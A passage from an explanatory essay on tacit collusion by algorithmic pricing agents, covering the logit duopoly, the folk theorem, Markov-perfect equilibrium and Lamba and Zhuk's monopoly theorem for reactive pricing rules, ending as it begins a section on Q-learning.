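# Tacit collusion by learned pricing agents and the Markov-perfect monopoly result

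## Pricing without messages and Markov-perfect equilibrium

Tacit collusion occurs when competing sellers keep their prices above the competitive level without an agreement or any exchange of messages. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to respond if it cuts. Economists have written about tacit collusion since at least the 1930s, and it has become a practical concern now that many sellers leave pricing to software. Hotels, airlines, car-rental companies and Amazon merchants use automated tools to update their prices, as Ellison notes in *Dynamic Competition*, a set of MIT lecture slides (2022).

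In the simplest version, two sellers offer similar products, and each uses a program to set its prices. Each program can see the other seller's posted price, but the programs exchange no other information.

The law mostly targets explicit collusion, in which sellers communicate and agree on a price. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), courts have read the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, as requiring an express agreement to coordinate on prices. Two programs that watch each other's prices but never communicate make no such agreement.

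A price above the competitive level is *supracompetitive* whatever its cause, but collusion is a narrower idea. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known simulations of self-taught pricing programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, they use "collusion" only for high prices that rest on a scheme of rewards and punishments. Two programs might also charge high prices because neither has learned that undercutting is profitable. Buyers lose as much either way, but high prices of that sort should disappear once one seller installs better software. Collusive prices should survive, because a seller that understands the scheme perfectly still has no reason to cut its price.

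### A worked example: the logit duopoly

Most experiments in this field use the same model market, the logit duopoly, with the parameters that Calvano and colleagues chose. Each customer buys from seller 1, buys from seller 2, or buys nothing. At prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1 wins this share of customers:

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

Here a = 2 is the quality of the product, and μ = 0.25 measures how different the two products are. The smaller μ is, the more readily customers switch for a small saving. Each unit costs c = 1 to supply, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1)q₁ per potential customer.

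The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, in which the sellers set prices only once. At this price, neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone. A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on each sale but loses some customers. The two effects balance when p − c = μ/(1 − q). With equal prices, that happens at about 1.47, where each seller serves 47 per cent of customers and the remaining 6 per cent buy nothing.

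The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. If both raise their prices together, neither loses customers to the other, and they lose only the customers who stop buying. The condition for the best price becomes p − c = μ/(1 − 2q), which holds at a price of about 1.93. At that price, 27 per cent of customers buy nothing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives the same two benchmark prices for this duopoly.

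The profits follow from the formula:

| Prices | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 |
| Both charge 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| Both charge 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 |
| Both charge 2.35 | 0.223 | 0 |

The last column gives the collusion index, the usual measure of collusion. It is the sellers' average profit minus the competitive profit, divided by the gap between monopoly and competitive profit. For a price of 1.70, the index is (0.304 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or 0.71. This price is halfway between the benchmarks but yields well over half of the extra profit, because profit barely changes with price near the monopoly level. An index of 0.7 can therefore make prices seem closer to the monopoly level than they are.

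The bottom row shows a second problem with the index. Sellers who both overshoot to 2.35 earn exactly what competitive sellers earn, and above that price the index turns negative. Lee therefore reports a separate index based on prices. Despite its name, the index also measures only how much extra profit the sellers make, not why they make it. A score of 0.7 is equally consistent with collusion and with two programs that never learned to compete.

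### Punishment and the folk theorem

When both sellers charge 1.93, each has an incentive to undercut the other. If the rival stays at 1.93, a seller's most profitable price is about 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.337 to 0.412 and lowers the rival's to 0.201. If the market opened for only one day, both sellers would act on this incentive, and the only stable price would be 1.47.

Sellers who meet repeatedly have something to lose. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a seller puts on profit one period ahead relative to profit now. Suppose both sellers follow this plan: charge 1.93 for as long as both have always done so, and charge 1.47 forever after any departure. Economists call the plan a grim trigger. Staying at 1.93 is worth 0.337/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 0.412 once and then 0.223 in every later period, which comes to 0.412 + 0.223δ/(1 − δ). Staying is better whenever

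δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4,

and Calvano and colleagues give the same threshold for their market. Their simulated sellers have a δ of 0.95, so they clear it easily.

Punishment can be temporary. Under a *reward-punishment strategy*, sellers respond to a price cut by charging low prices for a time and then return to high ones. At δ = 0.95, a single period at the competitive price is enough in this market because the best possible cut gains about 0.07 and one period of punishment costs about 0.11, so patient sellers can sustain the monopoly price with very mild threats.

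The threats must also be believable. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, each seller's strategy is optimal after every possible history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce. This condition excludes empty threats, such as one to sell at a ruinous loss for years. The grim trigger meets it because once each seller expects the other to charge 1.47 forever, neither can do better by charging a different price.

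More sellers make the arrangement harder to sustain. In Ellison's textbook case, N sellers offer an identical product, and the cheapest one takes the whole market. A seller that undercuts by a penny earns the full monopoly profit once instead of a 1/N share of it forever. The sellers can then sustain the monopoly price only if δ ≥ 1 − 1/N, a threshold of one half for two sellers and nine tenths for ten.

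Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a general result of this kind. It applies to any pair of average profits that the market can generate and that gives each of two sellers more than it could secure against the other's most hostile behaviour. If the sellers are patient enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium delivers that pair. The monopoly outcome meets these conditions, as do nearly all other outcomes. Two sellers who charge 1.47 in every period, whatever has happened before, are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. Patient sellers can also hold a price of 1.55 in equilibrium, or take turns charging the lower price. An economist who knows only that the sellers are patient can therefore forecast almost nothing about the price. Ellison advises economists either to adopt some theory of which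 equilibrium people select or to "accept our inability to forecast".

Ellison also thinks that tacit collusion is much rarer in practice than the condition on δ would suggest. One reason is that sellers often cannot see each other's prices. A seller with no customers today cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it or demand has disappeared. If it never retaliated, its rival could secretly cut prices without being punished, so it sometimes has to start a price war even when nobody has cheated. Online marketplaces remove much of this difficulty. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon's software interfaces let a seller retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query.

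### Strategies that ignore irrelevant history

One way to reduce the number of equilibria is to restrict what a strategy may depend on. The *payoff-relevant state* is the part of the past that still directly affects current or future profits. It includes a seller's remaining stock and today's cost of supply, but not the price a rival charged seven periods ago (Ellison's example).

Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, turned this intuition into a definition for games in general. They sort all possible histories into groups. Two histories may share a group if every player would rank its own future plans in the same order after either one, provided that the other players also respond only to the group. The coarsest grouping that meets this condition defines the state. A *Markov strategy* depends only on the state, and a *Markov-perfect equilibrium*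 is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a Markov strategy. The name comes from the mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied processes whose next step depends only on their current state.

Maskin and Tirole defend restricting attention to Markov strategies partly on practical grounds, because it removes many equilibria and makes models easier to estimate and simulate. They also argue that Markov strategies are the simplest strategies consistent with rational behaviour. These strategies exclude what Maskin and Tirole call bootstrapping, as in a grim trigger, where each seller reacts to past price cuts only because the other seller does.

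Ariel Rubinstein, whom Maskin and Tirole quote at length, criticised the restriction with the example of a bargainer who has demanded 60 per cent of the surplus seventeen times in a row. If the model confines that bargainer to strategies that ignore history, and the equilibrium demand is 50 per cent, the other side must still expect a demand of 50 per cent the eighteenth time. Maskin and Tirole reply that the other side is uncertain about what the bargainer wants, so the model should include beliefs that players update, and that a Markov version of equilibrium exists for such models too. The reply is fair for players who start with a model of each other, but it helps less with a program that works entirely by extrapolating from past play.

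Suppose the two sellers in the logit duopoly set their prices simultaneously in every period. Demand depends only on current prices and cost never changes, so past prices don't affect current profits. A market with a long record of prices at 1.93 is therefore in the same state as a market where one seller cut to 1.66 last period, and a Markov strategy must prescribe the same behaviour in both.

Sellers therefore cannot reward or punish each other. A seller's price today does not affect its rival's price tomorrow, so its best choice is the price that maximises today's profit. This is true for both sellers in every period, so each period's prices must form an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The logit duopoly has only one such equilibrium, so the only Markov-perfect outcome is a price of 1.47 in every period, however patient the sellers are. The restriction that narrows the folk theorem's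 wide range of equilibria also rules out collusion entirely, at least when sellers choose plain prices simultaneously.

### Maskin and Tirole's alternating moves

High prices return when the sellers take turns setting prices, a case Maskin and Tirole studied in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988). In their model, seller 1 sets a price in odd periods and seller 2 in even periods, and each price stands for two periods. When seller 1 moves, seller 2's price is already fixed for the current period. That price directly affects seller 1's profit, so it is part of the payoff-relevant state. A Markov strategy is now a reaction function, a rule that gives a seller's next price for each price its rival might have set.

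Their illustration uses an identical product with no production cost, and the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Demand is 1 − p, and prices come in sixths from 0 to 1. The joint profits at those seven prices are in the proportions 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, 0, so the monopoly price is 3/6 and each seller earns 4.5 when they share the market there. For δ close to 1, Maskin and Tirole found two quite different Markov-perfect equilibria in this one market:

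| Rival's standing price | Reply in the focal-price equilibrium | Reply in the undercutting cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 6/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| 5/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| 4/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 3/6 (monopoly) | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 or 3/6, at random | 0 |
| 0 | 3/6 | 0 or 5/6, at random |

In the focal-price equilibrium, the price reaches 3/6 and stays there. A seller that cuts to 2/6 takes the whole market for one period and earns 8. Its rival then drops to 1/6 and takes the market in turn. The first seller can then do no better than return to 3/6, earning nothing in that period. Over the three periods it earns 8, whereas staying at 3/6 would have earned it 13.5, so a patient seller does not cut. Raising the price is also unprofitable because the rival would not follow. Economists call this pattern, in which rivals match or beat a cut but ignore a rise, a kinked demand curve.

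In the other equilibrium, the sellers undercut each other step by step until the price reaches zero. Each then waits for the other to raise its price first, since whoever does so lets its rival start the next round of undercutting. Eventually one gives in and jumps to 5/6, and the undercutting starts again. This is called an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth. Undercutting makes sense here because each seller expects the other to undercut whatever it does. The sellers still earn far more than under competition. A patient seller that always gives in first collects 9 and then 5 in each round of six periods, an average of 2.3, or just over half of its 4.5 share of the monopoly profit.

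The general results are similar to those in the example. When sellers are patient and the price grid is fine, their combined profit at any stable price is at least four sevenths of the monopoly profit, so the competitive price cannot be stable. In a symmetric equilibrium of either type, they earn at least about half of the monopoly profit. Only one equilibrium gives them close to the full monopoly profit, and it is also the only symmetric equilibrium that they would never jointly want to leave for another. If the sellers set prices simultaneously instead, their Markov-perfect profit would be zero or nearly zero.

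In Maskin and Tirole's explanation, a rival responds to a price cut by cutting its own price to win back customers. This looks like punishment, but the rival would want to do it even if it had forgotten who started the price war. The high prices are therefore sturdier in one respect than those sustained by a grim trigger, which fails if the sellers know that the market will close on a fixed date. Nobody can punish a cut on the last day, so both sellers compete that day. That removes the threat that would deter a cut the day before, and so on back to the start. Maskin and Tirole proved that in the alternating game, prices stay away from the competitive level when the horizon is finite but long enough.

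The weak point is the assumption that sellers commit to a price for two periods. Maskin and Tirole showed that turn-taking can emerge without being imposed when sellers may skip a period, because each earns more by alternating than by setting prices simultaneously. But sellers must still keep a price for some time after setting it. Calvano and colleagues call that assumption controversial for software, which can change a price almost at once.

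### Two meanings of "Markov"

Computer scientists use the word "Markov" more loosely. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, the programmer decides what counts as the state. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, the state is the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 225 possible states when each seller can choose from 15 prices. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, take the last several public observations as the state and call the result a Markov game. Any policy that depends only on recent prices is then "Markov", whether or not those prices still affect anyone's profit.

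This condition is much weaker, and it allows punishment. Consider the rule "charge 1.93 if both sellers charged 1.93 last period, and otherwise charge 1.47". It needs one period of memory, so a computer scientist would call it a Markov policy. It is also the grim trigger, which Maskin and Tirole's definition excludes when sellers set prices simultaneously. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) treats Markov strategies as a special case of one-memory strategies, a broader class that allows reward and punishment. The paper also cites an earlier proof that one period of memory is enough to support any payoff the folk theorem allows, given sufficient patience. A report that pricing programs have settled on an equilibrium in "Markov policies" therefore does not establish whether threats hold the price up, and it barely narrows the range of possible prices.

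The strongest theoretical result on pricing software relies on Maskin and Tirole's stricter sense. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) let each seller commit for a while to a reactive pricing rule instead of a price. They proved that in every Markov-perfect equilibrium both sellers earn more than the competitive profit and at least one eventually earns about the monopoly profit or more. The sellers in that proof choose their rules by exact calculation, taking into account how the rival will revise its own. Many pricing programs now learn their behaviour through training or experience, and nobody calculates an equilibrium for them. Do these programs also keep prices high, do they do so for the same reason as the sellers in the proof, and what would make them stop?

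## The monopoly theorem for reactive pricing rules

Lamba and Zhuk's model has two sellers with the same costs and the same demand. Each chooses a pricing rule, a fixed mapping from the rival's current price to its own next price. Examples are "match whatever the rival charges" and "always charge 1.93". The rules have no memory, so they cannot include a grim trigger. A revised version of the 2022 paper is forthcoming in *American Economic Review: Insights*. *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2026) contains the proof for markets with many possible prices, along with several extensions.

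### Customers, reactions and revisions

Events in the model happen at three speeds. Customers arrive at random, on average λ per year. Prices can change at short, regular intervals of length Δt, when each program reads the rival's price and posts the reply its rule prescribes. Revisions are much rarer and also random, averaging μ per year for each seller. At a revision, a seller may switch to any other rule and set its first few prices by hand. It cannot change its rule between revisions.

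Once both rules are in force, prices usually settle quickly. If one program always charges the high price and the other matches it, both charge the high price after a single step. The number of steps before prices settle cannot exceed the number of possible price pairs. With ten prices and a change every minute, that is at most 100 minutes, while a rule that a seller revises five times a year stays in force for ten weeks on average. The main model therefore counts only the profits at settled prices. When Lamba and Zhuk included the profits earned before prices settle, they found that for small enough Δt the equilibria still correspond to those of the main model, except perhaps at a finite number of discount factors.

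Some pairs of rules could settle at more than one price. For example, two programs that match each other will stay at whichever price they both start at, high or low. The seller that revised last sets the opening prices, so it gets the outcome it prefers. Other pairs never settle, such as a program that matches its rival and one that does the opposite. The main model forbids a seller from starting such a cycle when it revises its rule, on the grounds that customers would find the cycle confusing or would wait for the low price. With only two possible prices, allowing cycles does not change where the sellers end up.

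Two random revisions never fall at the same moment. A seller that gets two in a row has no reason to change its rule the second time, because its rival's rule has not changed in between. The sellers therefore effectively take turns, as in Maskin and Tirole's alternating game, but they choose rules instead of prices. The rival's current rule affects profits until the rival next revises, so it is part of the payoff-relevant state. A Markov strategy therefore assigns a new rule to each rule the rival might be using.

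The time between turns is random, but a single number captures how much the future matters. Suppose a seller has just revised, and it now earns π per customer at the settled prices. It earns λπ a year until its rival revises, which happens at rate μ, and it discounts profits at an interest rate r. The period until the rival's revision is worth λπ/(r + μ), and each unit of value from that revision onwards is worth μ/(r + μ) today. Dividing everything by λ/r turns these values into average profit per customer:

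u = (1 − β)π + βv, where β = μ/(r + μ)

Here u is the value to a seller that is revising now, and v is its value when its rival next revises. The customer arrival rate drops out because it scales all profits equally. The effective discount factor β depends only on how often sellers revise relative to the interest rate. With five revisions a year and an interest rate of 5 per cent, it is 5/5.05, or about 0.99.

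### Four rules for two prices

Suppose each seller can charge only a low, competitive price or a high, monopoly price. There are then four possible rules: always low, always high, tit-for-tat (copy the rival's price) and reverse tit-for-tat (charge the opposite).

Take a market where each seller earns 2 per customer if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns 3 and the other earns nothing. The table gives the settled profits for every pair of rules, with the reviser's profit first:

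| Reviser's new rule | Rival: always low | Rival: always high | Rival: tit-for-tat | Rival: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Always high | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | cycle |
| Reverse tit-for-tat | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | cycle | 3, 0 |

A seller whose rival always charges the low price would earn nothing by charging the high price, and the rival, then earning 3, would have no reason ever to change its rule. The seller's remaining options are always low and tit-for-tat. Both lead to the low price and earn the seller 1 for now, so the choice depends on what the rival will do at its next revision.

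If the seller picks always low, the rival will face the same poor options that the seller faces now. If the seller picks tit-for-tat, the rival will face the third column of the table, where it can no longer undercut the seller. The seller's program answers any low price with a low price, so the rival earns 1 by staying low and 2 by going high. Staying low would not help the rival later either, since at best it would face tit-for-tat again after another spell of earning 1. The rival therefore raises its price, and the seller's program automatically matches it.

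Tit-for-tat thus costs the seller nothing now and earns it the monopoly profit later, so it is the best response to always low. The low price therefore cannot last. If both sellers were using always low, the first to revise would switch to tit-for-tat, and the other would raise its price at its next revision. With five revisions a year each, this takes less than four months on average. The high price then persists because a seller can raise its price by adopting tit-for-tat itself, and its rival then gains nothing by cutting its price.

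The threat in this argument is built into the pricing rule. The matching program responds to a price cut within one interval, and its owner cannot stop it before the next revision, so nobody has to decide to punish the cut.

### Three types of equilibrium

For other profit figures, the possible outcomes depend on two numbers, x and y. On the collusion index's scale, where the competitive profit is 0 and the monopoly profit is 1, a seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 1 + x, and the rival earns −y. So x measures the temptation to undercut, and y measures the harm to the rival. Both are positive, and y must be greater than x − 1, because otherwise the sellers would jointly earn at least as much with one high price and one low price as with two high ones.

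Lamba and Zhuk proved that a Markov-perfect equilibrium always exists and that it takes one of three forms. Each column below gives a seller's best reply to the rule its rival is using:

| Rival's current rule | Type I (x ≤ β) | Type II (x > β) | Type III (x > β and y < β(x − β)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat |
| Tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat or always high | tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat |
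| Always high | tit-for-tat or always high | always low | reverse tit-for-tat |
| Reverse tit-for-tat | always low | always low | reverse tit-for-tat |

Types I and II differ in how a seller treats a rival that always charges the high price. Undercutting such a rival gains x until the rival revises. The rival then answers with tit-for-tat, and both sellers earn 0 instead of 1 until the first seller's next turn, a loss with weight β. After that, both charge the monopoly price again. Undercutting is therefore profitable when x is greater than β. In both types, prices reach the monopoly level from any starting point.

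In type III, the result depends on the rules the sellers start with. They still reach the monopoly price if they start with always low or tit-for-tat. If they start with always high or reverse tit-for-tat, they take turns exploiting each other. When a seller revises its rule, it adopts reverse tit-for-tat and sets the opening prices so that its own is low and its rival's is high.

In the market with profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1, both x and y equal 1. Since β is always below 1, the condition for type II holds. Type III requires y to be below β(1 − β), which is at most 1/4. The monopoly price is therefore the only long-run outcome, however often the sellers revise.

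If the undercutting seller instead earns 3.5 and its victim 0.47, then x = 1.5 and y = 0.53. With β = 0.75, type III requires y to be below 0.75 × (1.5 − 0.75), or 0.5625, so alternation is possible. A seller that answered reverse tit-for-tat with always low would earn 3.5 until the rival's revision, then 1, then 2 forever, worth 2.19 on average. Joining the alternation would earn it 3.5 and 0.47 in turn, worth 2.20, which is only slightly more. The same figures also allow a type II equilibrium that leads to the monopoly price.

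Alternation would do little to increase competition in any case. In this example, the sellers together earn 3.97 per customer, against 4 at the monopoly price, so the collusion index is about 0.99. The conditions for type III imply that the index always exceeds (1 + β)/2 when sellers alternate. They also make alternation rare if revisions are frequent, because y must lie between x − 1 and β(x − β), an interval narrower than 1 − β. At β = 0.99, the interval is less than 0.01 wide. With x = 1.5 and y = 0.53, alternation is possible only for β between about 0.57 and 0.93. At 5 per cent interest, sellers that revise more often than once every 18 months or so have a β above this range.

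If y is greater than x, type III is impossible, since β(x − β) is always less than x. This condition means that undercutting lowers the victim's profit below the competitive level by more than it raises the undercutter's profit above the monopoly level. Lamba and Zhuk showed that this always holds for two standard kinds of demand: logit demand and linear demand, in which a seller's sales fall in proportion to its own price and rise in proportion to its rival's. With either, a market with two possible prices always ends at the monopoly price.

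Suppose the sellers in the previous section's logit duopoly can charge either 1.47 or 1.93. If they charge different prices, the cheaper seller earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. If they charge the same price, each earns 0.223 at 1.47 or 0.337 at 1.93, so x is about 0.27 and y is about 0.92. At β = 0.99 this is a type I equilibrium. A seller would not undercut even a rival that had committed unconditionally to 1.93, because the rival could revise ten weeks later.

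### Many prices and a weaker guarantee

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of prices. Three prices allow 27 rules, four allow 256, and five allow 3,125. Lamba and Zhuk therefore prove limits on what sellers can earn in any equilibrium of a market with many prices, rather than listing the equilibria.

Let the possible prices run from the competitive price p_C to the monopoly price p_M in equal steps of Δ, and let π(p, q) be a seller's profit per customer when it charges p and its rival charges q. Profits must satisfy some mild conditions, including that joint profit is highest when both sellers charge p_M, and revisers may not start cycles. Take any sequence of rules that the sellers adopt one after another in a Markov-perfect equilibrium. Then:

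- From the first response in the sequence onwards, each seller's expected profit is at least π(p_C, p_C).
- For at least one seller, there is a revision after which its expected profit never falls below (1 − β)π(p_M − Δ, p_M − Δ) + βπ(p_M, p_M).

"Expected profit" here is the discounted average from that point on, measured each time either seller revises its price. The bound in the second statement is a weighted average of the monopoly profit and the profit one price step below it. It approaches the monopoly profit when the price steps are small or β is close to 1. In the worst case, with three prices and β near zero, it equals the profit when both sellers charge the middle price.

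This conclusion is weaker than the one for two prices. It concerns profits rather than prices, and it guarantees near-monopoly profit to only one seller. The theorem guarantees the other seller no more than the competitive profit.

The gap reflects a real possibility. Lamba and Zhuk constructed an example with logit demand, a competitive price of 4, a monopoly price of 8, and whole-number prices in between. Each seller earns 1.90 per customer if both charge 4, and 2.95 if both charge 8. Suppose seller A uses the rule in the first two columns below:

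| B's price | A's reply | B's profit | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 2.41 | 3.39 |
| 7 | 6 | 2.29 | 3.16 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.08 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.32 | 1.80 |

A undercuts B by one step at every price except the lowest. B earns the most by charging 8 and letting A undercut it. If B also expects A to keep the rule whatever happens, B can do no better by changing its own rule. A is willing to keep the rule because it earns more than the monopoly profit. Lamba and Zhuk verified that this is an equilibrium for β of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.999, and for any β close enough to 1. In the same equilibrium, other starting points lead to both sellers charging 8.

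Customers fare about the same under both outcomes, since prices of 7 and 8 are both far above 4. The sellers' average profit of 2.90 gives a collusion index of 0.95. But A's rule looks like fierce competition to anyone who sees only that A keeps undercutting B.

The proof extends the argument about tit-for-tat. A seller can always secure at least the competitive profit by charging p_C indefinitely. It can also keep its current rule when its turn to revise comes, so it will change only if it expects to do at least as well. Expected profits therefore tend to ratchet upwards as sellers revise their rules.

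Suppose profits stop rising while both sellers earn less than the monopoly profit. One seller can add the clause "if the rival charges p_M, charge p_M" to its rule. This doesn't change current prices, because the rival isn't charging p_M, but it lets the rival earn more by switching to p_M at its next revision. The rival would switch, so the sellers could not have been stuck. Where profits stop rising, at least one seller must therefore earn the monopoly profit or more.

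In the remaining case, profits never settle, as when sellers alternate. The proof shows that both sellers eventually earn at least what they could get from their second-best plan, and that for at least one seller this is no lower than the bound. The shortfall of one price step comes from this case. Lamba and Zhuk believe that the shortfall could be removed for linear or logit demand, as in the market with two prices, but they have not proved it.

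### Salcedo's theorem and the frequency of revisions

The idea that choosing algorithms might drive firms to collude predates this model. *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) presented a theorem from a paper first circulated in 2015. Its model also has two similar sellers, random customers and random revisions, but it allows a much wider set of programs. A program can have any finite number of internal states, so it can remember past prices and carry out a grim trigger. Salcedo also requires only subgame-perfect equilibrium, so a seller's choice of program may depend on everything that has happened before.

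The conclusion is also stronger. If customers arrive often enough and revisions are rare enough relative to the interest rate, then in every subgame-perfect equilibrium the sellers' joint profit is almost certain to be close to the monopoly level once each seller has had a chance to revise.

Salcedo illustrates the mechanism with a market that opens for two days and has the same profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1. Seller 1 uses tit-for-tat, starting at the low price. Seller 2 can choose its program on the first day, and each seller can revise its program on the second with probability μ. If seller 2 charges the low price on day one, it earns 1. On day two it earns 1 again, or at most 3 if seller 1 revises, so its expected total is at most 2 + 2μ. If seller 2 charges the high price on day one, it earns nothing that day, but seller 1's program will copy the high price on day two. Seller 2 can then undercut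 it and earn 3, or at least 1 if seller 1 has revised, so its expected total is at least 3 − 2μ. When μ is below a quarter, seller 2 does better by charging the high price first, because seller 1's program responds predictably and seller 2 can expect to more than recover the lost profit on day two.

The difficulty with Salcedo's theorem is that revisions have to be very rare. The theorem applies as μ approaches zero with the interest rate fixed, so β approaches zero too. Lamba and Zhuk calculate that at 5 per cent interest, a β of 0.5 means a seller revises its software once every 20 years on average, and a β of 0.1 means once every 180 years. Five revisions a year give a β of about 0.99, and ten give 0.995.

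Their model shows why rare revisions favour the monopoly price. This is surprising at first, because impatient sellers compete in ordinary repeated games. Here, a seller who cares only about profits until the next revision cannot gain by undercutting a rival that uses tit-for-tat, because the rival responds at once. The seller instead raises its price to increase its immediate profit. Only the seller that adopted tit-for-tat had to think ahead, and only to choose between two rules that gave the same short-run profit.

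### What subgame-perfect equilibrium allows

Lamba and Zhuk also studied subgame-perfect equilibrium in their own model with two prices. They proved that the monopoly price is the only long-run outcome whenever

β/(1 − β) < min(1/4, x, y)/(1 + x + y).

With x = y = 1, the right-hand side is 1/12, so the condition holds for β below 1/13. This bound is sufficient but not necessary. Their computations for the same market show that monopoly is still the only outcome at β = 0.4, but that many outcomes are possible at β = 0.85. At 5 per cent interest, these values correspond to the following intervals between a seller's revisions:

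| β | Average time between revisions | Outcomes in subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/13 | More than 240 years | Monopoly only (proved) |
| 0.4 | 30 years | Monopoly only (computed) |
| 0.85 | 3.5 years | Many, including permanent competition (computed) |

Sellers who revise several times a year have values of β well beyond the last row of the table. At those values, many outcomes can again be equilibria, as in the folk theorem, including one in which both sellers always charge the low price.

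To see how competition survives, suppose that both sellers use always low in the market with profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1, and that one switches to tit-for-tat. In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, the other seller would respond by raising its price. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, it may refuse because of past play, if refusing is at least as profitable. At β = 0.85, raising its price would earn it 2 until the next revision and an average of at least 1 from then on, which is worth at least 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.15. It must therefore expect at least 1.15 from refusing, while the seller that switched must expect no more than 1, because otherwise the switch would have been worthwhile.

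Lamba and Zhuk searched for a sequence of rules that delivers exactly these values. The one they report begins with tit-for-tat, followed by thirteen revisions in a row to "always low". The next revisions are to "always high", "always low", "always high", "always low" twice and "always high" ten times, and the sequence continues with no visible pattern. They checked every possible sequence up to 15 revisions long, and all were similarly irregular. Sellers could follow such a plan only if each had very specific beliefs about the other's future choices, which Lamba and Zhuk consider unrealistic.

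This is their main reason for restricting attention to Markov-perfect equilibrium. They say the restriction is less severe than it sounds, because the rival's rule can take so many forms that a Markov strategy may still be complicated. They also consider high prices more surprising under this restriction than under subgame perfection, where the folk theorem already allows them. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* makes the same modelling choice and also finds that simple pricing rules can raise prices in Markov-perfect equilibrium.

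Even so, at realistic values of β, the restriction is what makes collusion unavoidable rather than merely possible. Salcedo's theorem does not need the restriction, but it requires revisions that are decades or centuries apart. Neither theorem shows that collusion is inevitable for sellers who revise often and may take history into account.

The argument from complexity also has limits. Lamba and Zhuk acknowledge that much of the complexity would disappear if both sellers could base their choices on a shared random signal, although they doubt that this makes sense for pricing software. More importantly, the irregular sequences are needed only to make refusal optimal for a seller that calculates perfectly. A seller that ignores its rival's tit-for-tat out of habit, or because it never noticed the change, will keep the price low without elaborate beliefs, so ruling out complicated equilibria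 does not rule out this failure.

### Can a seller read its rival's rule?

The argument assumes throughout that a reviser knows which rule its rival is using. Calvano and colleagues object to this assumption in Salcedo's work. They write that the result "hinges crucially" on whether each algorithm can periodically observe and "decode" its rivals while those rivals stay unchanged, and they call its practical relevance controversial. The objection also applies to Lamba and Zhuk's model.

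Lamba and Zhuk reply that a seller can find out its rival's rule by testing it. A rule that depends only on the current price has one response to each price, so a seller can learn the whole rule by trying every price once. If there are 100 possible prices and programs can change them every minute, the test takes 100 minutes, compared with about ten weeks until the rival's next revision. Even a seller that earned nothing during the test would lose only about a thousandth of its profit over those ten weeks, and this loss approaches zero as reactions become faster.

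The answer is convincing for rules without memory, but Lamba and Zhuk acknowledge that it may fail for others. A program with many internal states could take far longer to decipher, and a seller might have to choose its own rule while still unsure about its rival's. If the rival's program contains a grim trigger, one experimental price cut could also start a permanent price war, so the seller might prefer not to test at all. Lamba and Zhuk conjecture that their main results would hold if programs had only a few internal states, but they leave the cost of testing such programs to future research.

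Cheap testing also doesn't address the second half of the objection, which concerns the assumption that rivals stay unchanged in the meantime. A program that updates itself after every sale may have a different rule by the end of the test, partly because of the test. The seller would then be responding to a rule that no longer exists, and it could rely on its rival to match a high price only until the next update.

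### Six premises

The monopoly theorem therefore rests on six premises:

1. There are two sellers, and they are similar. They have the same costs and face the same demand, so what is profitable for one in a given position is profitable for the other.
2. The programs react so fast that only settled prices matter. A seller that undercuts tit-for-tat gains almost nothing before the reply arrives.
3. Rules stay fixed between revisions. A seller that adopts tit-for-tat cannot back out when its rival raises its price, which makes raising the price safe.
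4. A seller that is revising can work out its rival's rule cheaply. Otherwise a switch to tit-for-tat could go unnoticed, and the rival would have no reason to respond to it.
5. Sellers that are revising look ahead and optimise exactly. Always low and tit-for-tat earn the same at first against a rival that always charges the low price, so a seller chooses correctly only if it foresees the rival's next revision.
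6. Sellers that are revising respond only to the rival's current rule. If they could also respond to the history of play, permanent competition could be an equilibrium at realistic values of β.

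## Q-learning agents and whether their high prices are collusion

Most simulations of self-taught pricing software use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learning agent starts with no knowledge of demand or of its rival, and observes only the posted prices and its own profit. It keeps a table whose entry Q(s, p) estimates the discounted sum of current and future profit if it charges price p in state s and then always charges the price with the highest estimate. The state is usually the previous period's pair of prices.

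### Learning by trial and error

After each period, the agent revises a single entry in its table, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

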